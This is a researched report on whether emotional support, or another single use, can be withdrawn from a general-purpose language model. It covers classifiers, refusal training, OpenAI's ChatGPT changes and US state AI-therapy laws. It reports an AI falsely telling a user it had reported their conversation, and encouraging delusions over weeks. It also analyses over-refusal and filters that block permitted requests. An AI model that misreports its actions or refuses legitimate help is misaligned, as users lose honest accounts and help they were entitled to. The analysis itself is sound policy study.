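# Can one use be switched off in a general-purpose language model?

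## What it means to switch off one use of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train their models on vast collections of writing and then tune them to follow instructions. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the program uses to compute every reply. A request for a sonnet and a request for help with a tax form differ only in the input text, and the program uses the same weights for both.

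Developers used to build a separate language system for each task. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) describes how models trained to predict missing words turned out to be a good basis for answering questions, summarising documents and judging the tone of a review. Users can often give such a model a new task without changing its weights, by writing a prompt that describes the task in ordinary language and perhaps includes a few examples. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) treats this adaptability to many tasks as the defining feature of foundation models.

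People use language models for many purposes. Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are the most common uses in OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. Emotional matters made up only 2.9% of conversations in Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), which drew on about 4.5 million conversations. But chatbots have so many users that even a small share of use involves many people. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the audit office of the US Congress.

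A lab might want to stop serving one of these uses, or a legislature might order it to. Narrow withdrawal means stopping a general-purpose model from serving one use while leaving its other uses unchanged. The model has no separate component for emotional support that an engineer could remove, so the lab has to decide which requests count as emotional support.

### Purpose and vocabulary

Switching off one use of a language model means switching off a use domain, a class of requests defined by what the user wants help with, such as emotional support or virology. Defining a domain by its words would be much easier to program, but it would include some requests that don't belong and miss some that do.

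In the counselling conversations in its 2025 study, Anthropic found two different groups of people. Some were working through anxiety, chronic symptoms or stress at work. Others used Claude to draft clinical documents and assessment materials, which suggests that they were mental health professionals. The two groups share much of their vocabulary, including the word "therapy", but a lab that wanted to withdraw emotional support would have no reason to stop the professionals' paperwork.

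Researchers who study needless refusals include harmless prompts that look risky in their test sets. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) presents a benchmark of 580 prompts, 340 safe and 240 unsafe. Only the wording of the safe prompts looks risky, so a model that refuses them is reacting to the wording and not the intent.

Purpose is harder to identify than wording because a single message may not reveal it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, labelled each user message using the previous five turns as context. It then gave each conversation its majority label, since intent can change during a conversation. Anthropic also found that longer counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, which was not what the person had come for.

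Even people who have read the whole transcript disagree about how to classify a conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) gives the example of a conversation about a difficult situation at work, which can include advice about a colleague, career coaching and talk of burnout that might be clinically significant. On a validation set of 100 conversations, human raters and Claude agreed on the type 84.3% of the time. Some of the apparent error in any system that sorts requests is therefore disagreement about the definition, which a better detector will not remove.

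### Feature, willingness, ability

"Switching off" a use can mean three things. In the first, a lab withdraws a marketed feature, such as a counsellor persona in a menu or a page that advertises the product for stress. The model stays the same, so a user who types the same request into the ordinary chat window may well get the same help.

Switching off a use can mean making the model decline when someone asks for help with it. The model keeps the underlying knowledge. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for restricting AI models after release, points out that training on human feedback does not directly remove a dangerous capability and only steers the model away from dangerous outputs.

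A developer can also try to remove the ability itself. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is much less like deleting a file than lawmakers tend to assume, because nobody can cleanly remove one piece of information from a model's weights. A developer can leave documents out of the training data and train a new model, at great expense, but the new model may still produce something similar by generalising from what remains. In the paper's example, a developer who removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data has not removed enough, because pictures of people dressed as him for Halloween remain. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form would work, but it would also remove a great deal else.

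Emotional support seems to me harder to switch off than talk about Spiderman, because consoling someone draws on the same command of language that a model needs for fiction, condolence notes and customer service.

Emotional support is the harder of the two to switch off, because no particular set of documents contains it. A lab also can't control how a person uses a reply. For example, a widower can ask for a scene in which a counsellor consoles a widower, and read it for comfort.

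### Where a restriction can go

Terms of use are the outermost place to switch off a use. Any company that offers access to a model can write them, and they restrict what people may do without changing the model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bar customers from offering tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that some lawyers celebrated a ban when OpenAI reworded its rules on legal and medical advice in October 2025, but that ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked.

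A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's message, such as an instruction to discuss only cooking. The lab or any business that builds a product on the lab's model can write one. It costs almost nothing and takes effect at once, but Bogen and colleagues describe such instructions as generally imprecise.

A classifier gate is a separate system that reads a request or a reply and can block it or send it elsewhere, often to a less capable model (an arrangement known as fallback). The lab can run a gate on all its traffic, and a business can add its own in front of its product. The gate has to recognise the subject it blocks, so the system as a whole still contains knowledge of that subject even if the main model does not.

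Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests. A newer variant, safe completion, trains it to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. Both require retraining the weights, which only the lab can do for a closed model. If the weights are public, anyone with the hardware can retrain them, including people who want to remove the refusals.

The developer can go further and target the knowledge in the model's weights. It can filter the training data beforehand or apply unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Unlearning requires access to the weights.

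Account and age checks restrict people rather than requests. A provider can block known abusers, keep minors out of certain conversations, or lift a restriction for vetted users through a trusted access programme. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes two such programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Whoever manages the accounts can apply these checks, but they are only as reliable as the evidence of identity they use.

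A lab can act at more than one of these places at once. For example, it can train a model to decline a request, put a gate in front of the model, and exempt a vetted hospital from the gate.

### Eight requests at the boundary

Which conversations count as a use depends on how the use is defined. The narrow definition, from Anthropic's usage policy, covers "assessing, diagnosing, or treating a mental health condition" but not wellness education on subjects such as sleep and stress. The policy allows advice covered by this definition if a qualified person reviews it. The broad definition, from Anthropic's 2025 research, covers personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological needs, including advice on relationships and problems at work. The last column adds a crude filter that flags any message containing "therapist", "depress" or "suicide".

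| Request | Narrow definition | Broad definition | Word filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Act as my therapist. I keep having panic attacks." | In | In | Flags |
| 2. "I've felt empty for two months. What's wrong with me?" | In | In | Passes |
| 3. "Worry about work keeps me awake until three. How do I get to sleep?" | Out | In | Passes |
| 4. "My boss mocks me in meetings and I dread Mondays. What do I do?" | Out | In | Passes |
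| 5. "Help me write a letter to the boyfriend I'm leaving." | Out | In | Passes |
| 6. "Write a kind text to my friend, who is depressed." | Out | Out | Flags |
| 7. "Explain how therapists treat depression, for my psychology essay." | Out | Out | Flags |
| 8. "Write the chapter of my novel where Anna plans her suicide." | Out | Out | Flags |

Requests 3, 4 and 5 are all ordinary, but whether they count as the switched-off use depends on the definition. The sleepless worker's request would change classification again if the worker asked which pill to take, because the policy containing the narrow definition also covers recommending medication. Requests 5 and 6 are both short personal messages, yet Anthropic's researchers told their classifier to count help with a personal letter as a real exchange and to exclude comforting messages written for others. That rule may be sensible for research,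 but it would be hard to explain to people whose requests were refused because of it.

Statutes have the same problem. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. "Improve" could cover helping the sleepless worker, but the Act's exemption for public self-help materials could exempt that help.

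The apparent size of the domain also depends on how it is defined. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, including about money and legal trouble, and found that they made up roughly 6% of the total. That is about twice the 2025 figure, but the two studies counted different things, so the difference is weak evidence of growth.

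### Three tests

False negatives are requests in the withdrawn domain that still get an answer, and they indicate how much of the domain the model still serves. Adjacent help is legitimate help close to that domain, such as the psychology essay. False positives are permitted requests that the system blocks or flags, and they indicate how much adjacent help disappears. When the model itself declines a permitted request, researchers call it over-refusal. Displacement occurs when users move to another source after the first closes to them.

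Three fractions describe the errors:

- Sensitivity is the share of target requests that the system catches: target requests caught ÷ all target requests.
- Specificity is the share of other requests that it lets through: other requests let through ÷ all other requests.
- Precision is the share of flagged requests that truly belong to the domain: target requests caught ÷ all requests flagged.

The word filter flags four of the eight requests. Under the narrow definition, it catches one of the two targets (sensitivity 1/2) and lets through three of the six other requests (specificity 1/2). Under the broad definition, it catches one of the five targets (sensitivity 1/5) and blocks all three of the other requests (specificity 0). Precision is 1/4 under both definitions. Because the same filter has different error rates under the two definitions, an error rate means little without the definition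 used to calculate it.

Precision also depends on how rare the domain is. If 2.9% of a million conversations were emotional, a much better gate, with sensitivity and specificity both at 95%, would catch 27,550 of the 29,000 targets. It would also flag 48,550 of the other 971,000 conversations, so only a little over a third of its flags would be right. If the domain were ten times rarer, about one flag in twenty would be right. Classifiers that look for mental health crises have the same problem.

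A gate can have high specificity and still block much of the adjacent help, because most traffic is far from the boundary and easy to let through, such as requests about recipes and spreadsheets. Suppose that 50,000 of those 971,000 conversations are adjacent help, and that a gate wrongly blocks half of them and nothing else. Its specificity is still 97.4%. The fair measure of lost help is therefore the error rate among requests for adjacent help. The harm also depends on what happens after a false positive, since a student who gets a weaker model's answer loses less than one who gets a refusal.

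These fractions do not measure displacement. A gate could catch every request in the domain and block nothing else, and the people it turned away might find a professional, a worse chatbot or nobody. The provider's records are a poor guide to which of these happens. In Anthropic's 2026 study, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends or a professional, and some said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not tell from transcripts whom people would have asked instead, and proposed follow-up interviews to learn what they did afterwards. After a block, the provider knows even less because the conversation it might have studied never takes place.

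## ChatGPT and emotional distress: restrictions tightened, loosened and split by age

Since August 2025 OpenAI has repeatedly changed how ChatGPT replies to people in distress, and in 2026 it set stricter rules for teenagers than for adults, but it has never withdrawn emotional support. Like these changes, a withdrawal would first require the system to recognise which messages are about distress, so the changes give some idea of how well a lab could block this use if it tried.

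### Counting people and counting messages

Emotional support makes up a small share of ChatGPT's messages, but many people seek it at some point. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a study by OpenAI staff and a Harvard economist, classed 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, based on a random sample of 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. Gizmodo pointed out that the study excluded users under 18, and cited separate research in which about half of adult users had turned to a chatbot for psychological support within a year. Both findings can be right, because someone who asks for recipes all year and for comfort once after a funeral counts as one person in a survey but adds only a few messages to OpenAI's total.

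The 1.9% probably leaves out some emotional support. The researchers classed 28.3% of use as practical guidance, which would probably include a question about how to sleep when worried about work.

Signs of crisis are much rarer. The estimates below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), which gives separate rates for users and messages but none for conversations.

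| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. ABC7 News based its headline, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, on that calculation. The three groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once. The two suicide rates also use different definitions, so dividing one by the other would not show how many such messages a suicidal user sends.

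These rates cover only what people type and OpenAI's detector picks up. They exclude someone who is suicidal but only asks ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet. OpenAI also warned that small differences in measurement can change such low rates considerably.

### Personal decisions and safe completion

OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and reply with sympathy, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The models also directed suicidal users to helplines, and a classifier blocked replies that went against this training.

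On August 4, 2025, OpenAI extended its guidance to ordinary personal decisions. If a user asked whether to leave a boyfriend, ChatGPT was supposed to stop giving a verdict and instead ask questions and help the user weigh the choice. The change covered requests well outside mental illness that count as emotional support only under a broad definition.

GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with safe completion, became ChatGPT's default model the same month. Earlier refusal training taught models either to help fully or to decline, depending on what the user seemed to intend. But intent is often impossible to tell. A nurse and someone planning suicide could ask about the dangerous dose of a painkiller in exactly the same words. OpenAI's researchers argued that refusal training is brittle in such cases, because a model that misjudges intent either fully helps someone who may use the answer to do harm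 or refuses someone with a legitimate need.

Safe completion assesses the model's reply instead of the user's intent. During training, each reply's helpfulness score is multiplied by its safety score. A reply that seriously breaks the safety rules scores almost zero, however helpful it is, and among safe replies the more helpful ones score higher. The nurse and the suicidal person might both get an explanation of why overdoses are dangerous and where to get urgent help, without a dose figure. OpenAI described the result as a partial or high-level answer in place of unsafe detail.

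The nurse still gets a vaguer answer, but the loss is harder to measure than a refusal, which is easy to see and count. A user may never know that the model left anything out.

### Long conversations and routing

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. On August 26 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. The company also said that its classifier had let some content through because it rated the content as less severe than it was.

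A lab that trained a model to refuse emotional support could expect the same weakness, and the people it most wanted to turn away might be the ones who have the longest conversations. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler analysed an extreme case, using more than a million words of transcripts from Allan Brooks. ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks for nearly a month in the belief that the world's fate was in his hands. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him, so the signs were detectable. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, it falsely said it was doing so.

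In September 2025 OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations, moving them from one model to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies. Routing resembles fallback, except that the flagged message goes to a model OpenAI considers better suited to it rather than to a less capable one.

Some users disliked being switched between models. The software developer Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to "strong reactions" from users of GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI has since retired. Turley said ChatGPT routed each message separately, switched models only temporarily, and named the active model if the user asked. One sentence about a dead parent could therefore bring in a different model mid-chat, and the user might notice only a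 change in tone. For someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner, this was a loss even if the new reply was safer.

### The October 2025 update

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's answers. OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

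| Area | Undesired replies in real traffic, against the August GPT-5 | Undesired replies as judged by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Replies that met OpenAI's rules on a hard test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | Down 65% | Down 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | Down 65% | Down 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | Down about 80% | Down 42% | 50% to 97% |

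The clinicians' ratings improved less than the automated test results. On psychosis and mania, the share of replies that failed the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of almost 90%, while the clinicians found one of about 40%. The clinicians would be expected to find the larger drop, because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI says was worse in mental health emergencies than the first GPT-5, the baseline for the automated test. The two evaluations used different conversations, so the gap is weak evidence, but it may mean that the model learned OpenAI's written rules better than it learned what a psychiatrist would want. Psychiatrists don't fully agree on what a good reply is either, since the clinicians reached the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time.

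ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time, but that figure appears to come from the suicide test, for which OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. OpenAI cautioned that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use.

On October 14, between the update and the publication of these results, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company would loosen its rules. He wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He said the company could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools.

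The October figures support only part of this. They indicate that ChatGPT gave fewer bad replies to people in distress, but they do not measure how often it had restricted its replies to people who were not in distress, which was the problem Altman described. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how large that problem was or whether it shrank.

OpenAI did report one check on ordinary use in May 2026, when it began giving ChatGPT short safety summaries of warning signs from earlier chats. It found no meaningful user preference between everyday replies written with the summaries and those written without them. That is mildly reassuring, but most everyday chats have nothing to do with distress. People who write about sad or violent things for ordinary reasons are the most likely to notice a difference, and their preferences would barely affect an average over everyday chats.

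### Why OpenAI kept the domain open

OpenAI continues to offer support mainly because it thinks ChatGPT can do some good. It says the model can give people room to work through their feelings and then guide them towards friends, family or a professional. In August 2025 it was considering a network of licensed therapists that people could reach through ChatGPT. A complete block on these conversations would remove the chance to refer someone, and Altman's complaint about lost usefulness would apply to it even more strongly.

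Critics doubt that the model detects problems well enough to do this safely. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT and three other chatbots with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab in November 2025. It found that they had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide, but consistently failed to recognise other conditions that affect young people. It called them fundamentally unsafe for teenagers' mental health support.

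This criticism also counts against a block. If ChatGPT misses an eating disorder that a teenager only hints at, a block that relies on the same recognition would miss it too, and the teenager would keep talking to a model that was supposed to be closed to them. OpenAI's experience is good evidence that a lab can change most of its model's replies in a domain within a few months, but much weaker evidence that a lab could stop those replies altogether, because even the improved model broke the rules in 3% to 9% of OpenAI's hard cases.

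### A separate version for teenagers

OpenAI had long set one ideal behaviour for all users, and it moved away from this in stages. On August 18, 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. These accounts use the same underlying model as others, but OpenAI applies extra settings, prompts and classifiers to them.

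The restrictions cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and sexual content. ChatGPT should also avoid romantic language with teenagers, and should not encourage dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can get alerts about some high-risk conversations. OpenAI said it wanted to reduce harmful content while still letting teenagers learn, create and explore, so it again chose to change how ChatGPT replies instead of blocking the subject.

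Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August. It ran the same prompts again after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000, and published the results in October as *ChatGPT for Teens*. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, and the testers counted what ChatGPT offered in reply to those.

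| Reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific type of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is only about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The share of replies with hotlines fell more overall, but the change varied by topic. It dropped from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts. Replies after the launch were also about half as long, which may explain some of the missing content. Common Sense Media acknowledged that the model itself may have changed between July and September for reasons unrelated to the teen version, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the new settings.

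ChatGPT also offered crisis resources when they were not needed. The psychiatrists had judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) called for a referral, but ChatGPT gave one in 27 of its replies. In the same set of tests, it missed about a quarter of the warranted referrals. An unneeded phone number does little harm, but if OpenAI had barred conversations about emotional distress and used the same judgement to decide whom to refuse, ChatGPT would probably have refused to answer a teenager asking about ADHD.

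Parental alerts performed poorly in Common Sense Media's tests. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent got an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for that long. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced any alerts, four in total.

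Splitting the rules by age also requires knowing who is a teenager. Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and sent roughly 1,000 prompts about middle school, puberty and locker combinations over seven days. ChatGPT's replies referred to the user as 13, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teen version. Teenagers can apparently get the adult rules by entering a false birth year.

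Some restrictions held. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay throughout, and the clinical reviewers thought much of what it wrote about mental health was sound. For example, it declined to give a 13-year-old with signs of an eating disorder a minimum calorie count, and told her to see a doctor. Common Sense Media still rated the product an unacceptable risk and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe. Robbie Torney, who directs the nonprofit's AI programmes, said in Dupré's *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026) that the new version did not behave very differently from the old one. The tests support this for friend-like talk, where many replies were almost word for word the same as before.

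### Questions about past attacks

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out. It will not piece together the course of an attack or explain what weapons the attacker had and where the weapons came from, and it will avoid detailed comparisons of the harm different attacks did. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognise warning signs.

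ChatGPT also limits the practical information it gives teenagers about weapons and security systems, even when the question seems harmless. OpenAI said the changes were meant to prevent real-world violence. They came as AI companies faced growing scrutiny over young users and over their role in detecting threats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

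In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described training ChatGPT to distinguish threats from mentions of violence for fictional, historical, political or personal reasons. The October limits on past attacks instead restrict the subject itself, so applying them does not require working out why someone is asking.

That should make the rule easier to enforce, because a named massacre is much easier to recognise than a motive. But a criminology student comparing attacks loses the same help as someone planning one. Under the new rule, the student's blocked question doesn't count as a false positive, because OpenAI has decided to block it. A lab can lower its measured error rate this way without helping any more people.

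How much the rule prevents is uncertain. OpenAI said it would withhold these details even where other websites provide them, so a determined person can still look them up. Both that person and the student lose a tool that gathers the details in one place and answers follow-up questions, but they can do the work by hand.

OpenAI also announced limits that depend on a user's behaviour. If recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. It will also be able to end a chat if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) noted that the company did not define warning signs or publish the number of chats ended. Without those details, it is hard for horror writers, for example, to judge how likely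 the limits are to affect them.

### The people who read flagged chats

Human reviewers could in principle correct some of these mistakes. When someone seems to be planning to harm others, OpenAI sends the conversation to a small team, which can ban the account. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may tell the police. It made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't judge how many were warranted.

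Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the team as tiny and unable to keep up with the millions of messages it has to search. Complaints from users may also go unanswered. In September 2025 researchers reported 20 harmful replies that ChatGPT had given to an account registered to a 13-year-old, and OpenAI answered only one of the reports within two weeks, according to Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

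Reviewing conversations about emotional distress would be a far larger job. If OpenAI had people read one conversation from each of the 1.2 million weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, it would need 2,500 full-time readers, assuming five minutes per conversation and a 40-hour week. They would read some of the most private things that people write. OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police.

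## State bans on AI therapy in the United States

OpenAI decided how ChatGPT should talk to people in distress, but several US states now restrict that choice by law. The bans rely largely on states' power to license mental health professionals, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Legislatures wrote licensing law for people who take on clients, and it fits a general-purpose chatbot badly because the same program that discusses panic attacks also drafts emails and plans holidays.

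### The Illinois Act

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on August 1, 2025, and it took effect immediately. The law bars any individual, corporation or other entity from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy to the public in the state, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy.

The Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve mental or behavioural health, whatever the seller calls them. It bans providing therapy as well as advertising it, so a company could break the law without using the word. But the definition depends on the purpose of the service, and the Act does not specify whether that means the company's purpose or the user's. OpenAI could argue that it provides ChatGPT for writing, coding and general questions. A regulator could answer that someone who asks ChatGPT to treat their panic attacks,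 and gets a treatment plan, has received therapy as the Act defines it.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help materials. A chatbot can't use the first two exemptions, because religious counselling must come from clergy or other religious leaders, and peer support from people who have lived through mental illness or addiction. The self-help exemption is more promising for a chatbot company. It covers materials and educational resources that are available to the public and do not claim to offer therapy. A book on insomnia clearly qualifies, but it is harder to say whether a chatbot's reply to one person with insomnia is a "material". If it is, the exemption then depends on what the company claims about its product, including in advertising.

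Licensed therapists face much stricter rules. They may use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping notes and finding referrals, but for some of these tasks they need the client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes a session. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect emotions or mental states, issue treatment plans the therapist has not approved, or engage in "therapeutic communication" with clients. Such communication includes offering emotional support, reassurance or empathy to someone in distress.

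That definition is very broad, but it applies only in a clinical or professional setting, and the ban that uses it binds only licensed professionals. A therapist in Chicago can't give her clients a chatbot that comforts them between sessions, even one she chose and checks every week, but those clients can talk to ChatGPT on their own whenever they like. The rule on detecting emotions also seems to stop her from using the kind of detector that OpenAI runs on ChatGPT to find suicidal users.

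The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each one, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not define what counts as a single violation, which matters more for a large company than the $10,000 limit. A thousand conversations could cost OpenAI $10 million if each counted separately, but if offering the product counted as one violation, the maximum would be $10,000, a negligible amount for the company.

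### How the other states differ

State legislatures introduced more than 280 bills on AI and health care in the first half of 2026, and 29 became law, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Only a few of the new laws concern AI therapy, and people who list such laws disagree about which are bans. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) names Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *State laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a comparison published by an app maker, counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy. It includes Utah and omits Colorado and Maine, but it lists only laws that Moen could read on an official source.

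Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a ban. Greenberg Traurig's *Behavioral Health Law Ledger June 2026* (2026) grouped Colorado with states that prohibit chatbots from acting as licensed professionals or being misrepresented as such. A company can stop misrepresenting a chatbot without changing what the chatbot does.

| State | Date | What the law restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | In force August 2025 | Providing, advertising or offering therapy without a licensed professional |
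| Rhode Island | In force June 2026 | Offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional |
| Maine | In force July 2026 | Providing, advertising or offering therapy without a licensed professional |
| Vermont | Enacted June 2026 | Offering mental health services without a professional, except in approved research |
| Colorado | Enacted June 2026 | AI therapy chatbots, and some uses of AI by psychotherapists |
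| Nevada | In force July 2025 | Presenting AI as a therapist, or offering AI programmed specifically for mental health care |
| Tennessee | In force July 2026 | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional |
| Utah | In force May 2025 | Selling users' data and targeting advertisements; mental health chatbots remain legal |

Moen found that Rhode Island copied the structure of the Illinois Act almost word for word. The law firm Orrick's guide to the state's AI laws, *Rhode Island*, lists similar limits on what therapists may hand over to AI. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) describes a Maine rule that also closely resembles the one in Illinois but treats a breach as an unfair trade practice.

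Vermont's law exempts studies approved by a research ethics board or privacy board, according to DHInsights, so a university there could test an AI therapist on volunteers. The Illinois Act has no such explicit exemption, so evidence that might justify loosening its ban may have to come from other states.

Nevada's law bars a provider from stating or implying that its AI is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. It also bars offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation, higher than in Illinois. Tennessee's law is a single sentence about advertising. It carries a penalty of $5,000 and, according to the legislature's summary, lets individuals sue.

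Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates how companies run them. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before someone uses it, again if they return after seven days away, and whenever they ask. Companies can't sell what users type or use it to target advertisements. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains a defence if the state accuses it of breaking the law.

### California's veto

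California came close to passing a ban, SB 903, which state senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2026. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists its sponsors as associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers. The board, which licenses therapists, supported the bill on condition that legislators amend it.

SB 903 would have banned anyone from offering or advertising therapy provided by a companion chatbot in California, according to Senator Padilla's office. It would also have limited how clinics used AI to screen patients and decide how urgently they needed care, and required specific consent before AI recorded a session, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. An AI could have scored a mental health questionnaire, but a professional would have had to interpret the result.

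California's SB 903 passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0 at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30. He objected to the breadth of its restrictions, including a rule that professionals directly approve routine screening decisions, according to *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a post on the physician's blog Nonalgorithmic. He also invited legislators to keep working on the subject.

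The screening rule concerned clinics, so the veto is weak evidence that Newsom wants to let chatbots act as therapists. On the same day, he signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions the state reserves for licensed clinicians. Much of AB 1979 is about hospitals and other health facilities, but if courts also applied that bar to consumer chatbots, California could end up with something like the ban Newsom had just vetoed.

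### Applying the laws to ChatGPT

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to act as their therapist because they keep having panic attacks, and it replies with a plan for gradually facing the places they avoid. If OpenAI does not advertise ChatGPT as a mental health professional, Tennessee's law probably does not apply.

The outcome in Nevada is less certain. OpenAI built ChatGPT for general use, but a regulator might point out that clinicians wrote ideal replies to train it to respond to distress. If ChatGPT agrees to the request and calls itself the user's therapist, the state could also argue that OpenAI has implied that ChatGPT is a therapist. OpenAI could probably address that objection by training ChatGPT to explain that it is not a therapist and then give the same plan.

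In Illinois that disclaimer should matter less, because the plan looks like treatment with or without it. Diagnosis is also a problem. If a user writes that they have felt empty for two months and asks what is wrong, a reply that names depression as the likely cause comes close to a diagnosis, while one that explains depression and suggests seeing a doctor is closer to educational material. The two replies might differ by one sentence, and OpenAI would have to make the model reliably give the second.

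None of the eight laws appears to forbid a consumer chatbot from discussing distress. Other state laws set rules for when it does. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that laws on companion chatbots commonly cover how a chatbot should handle a crisis, and Moen notes that these laws require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services. New York has since enacted wider limits on how companion chatbots behave with children (Associated Press, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). A company that blocked every message about suicide without offering a crisis line would break the referral rules wherever they covered its product.

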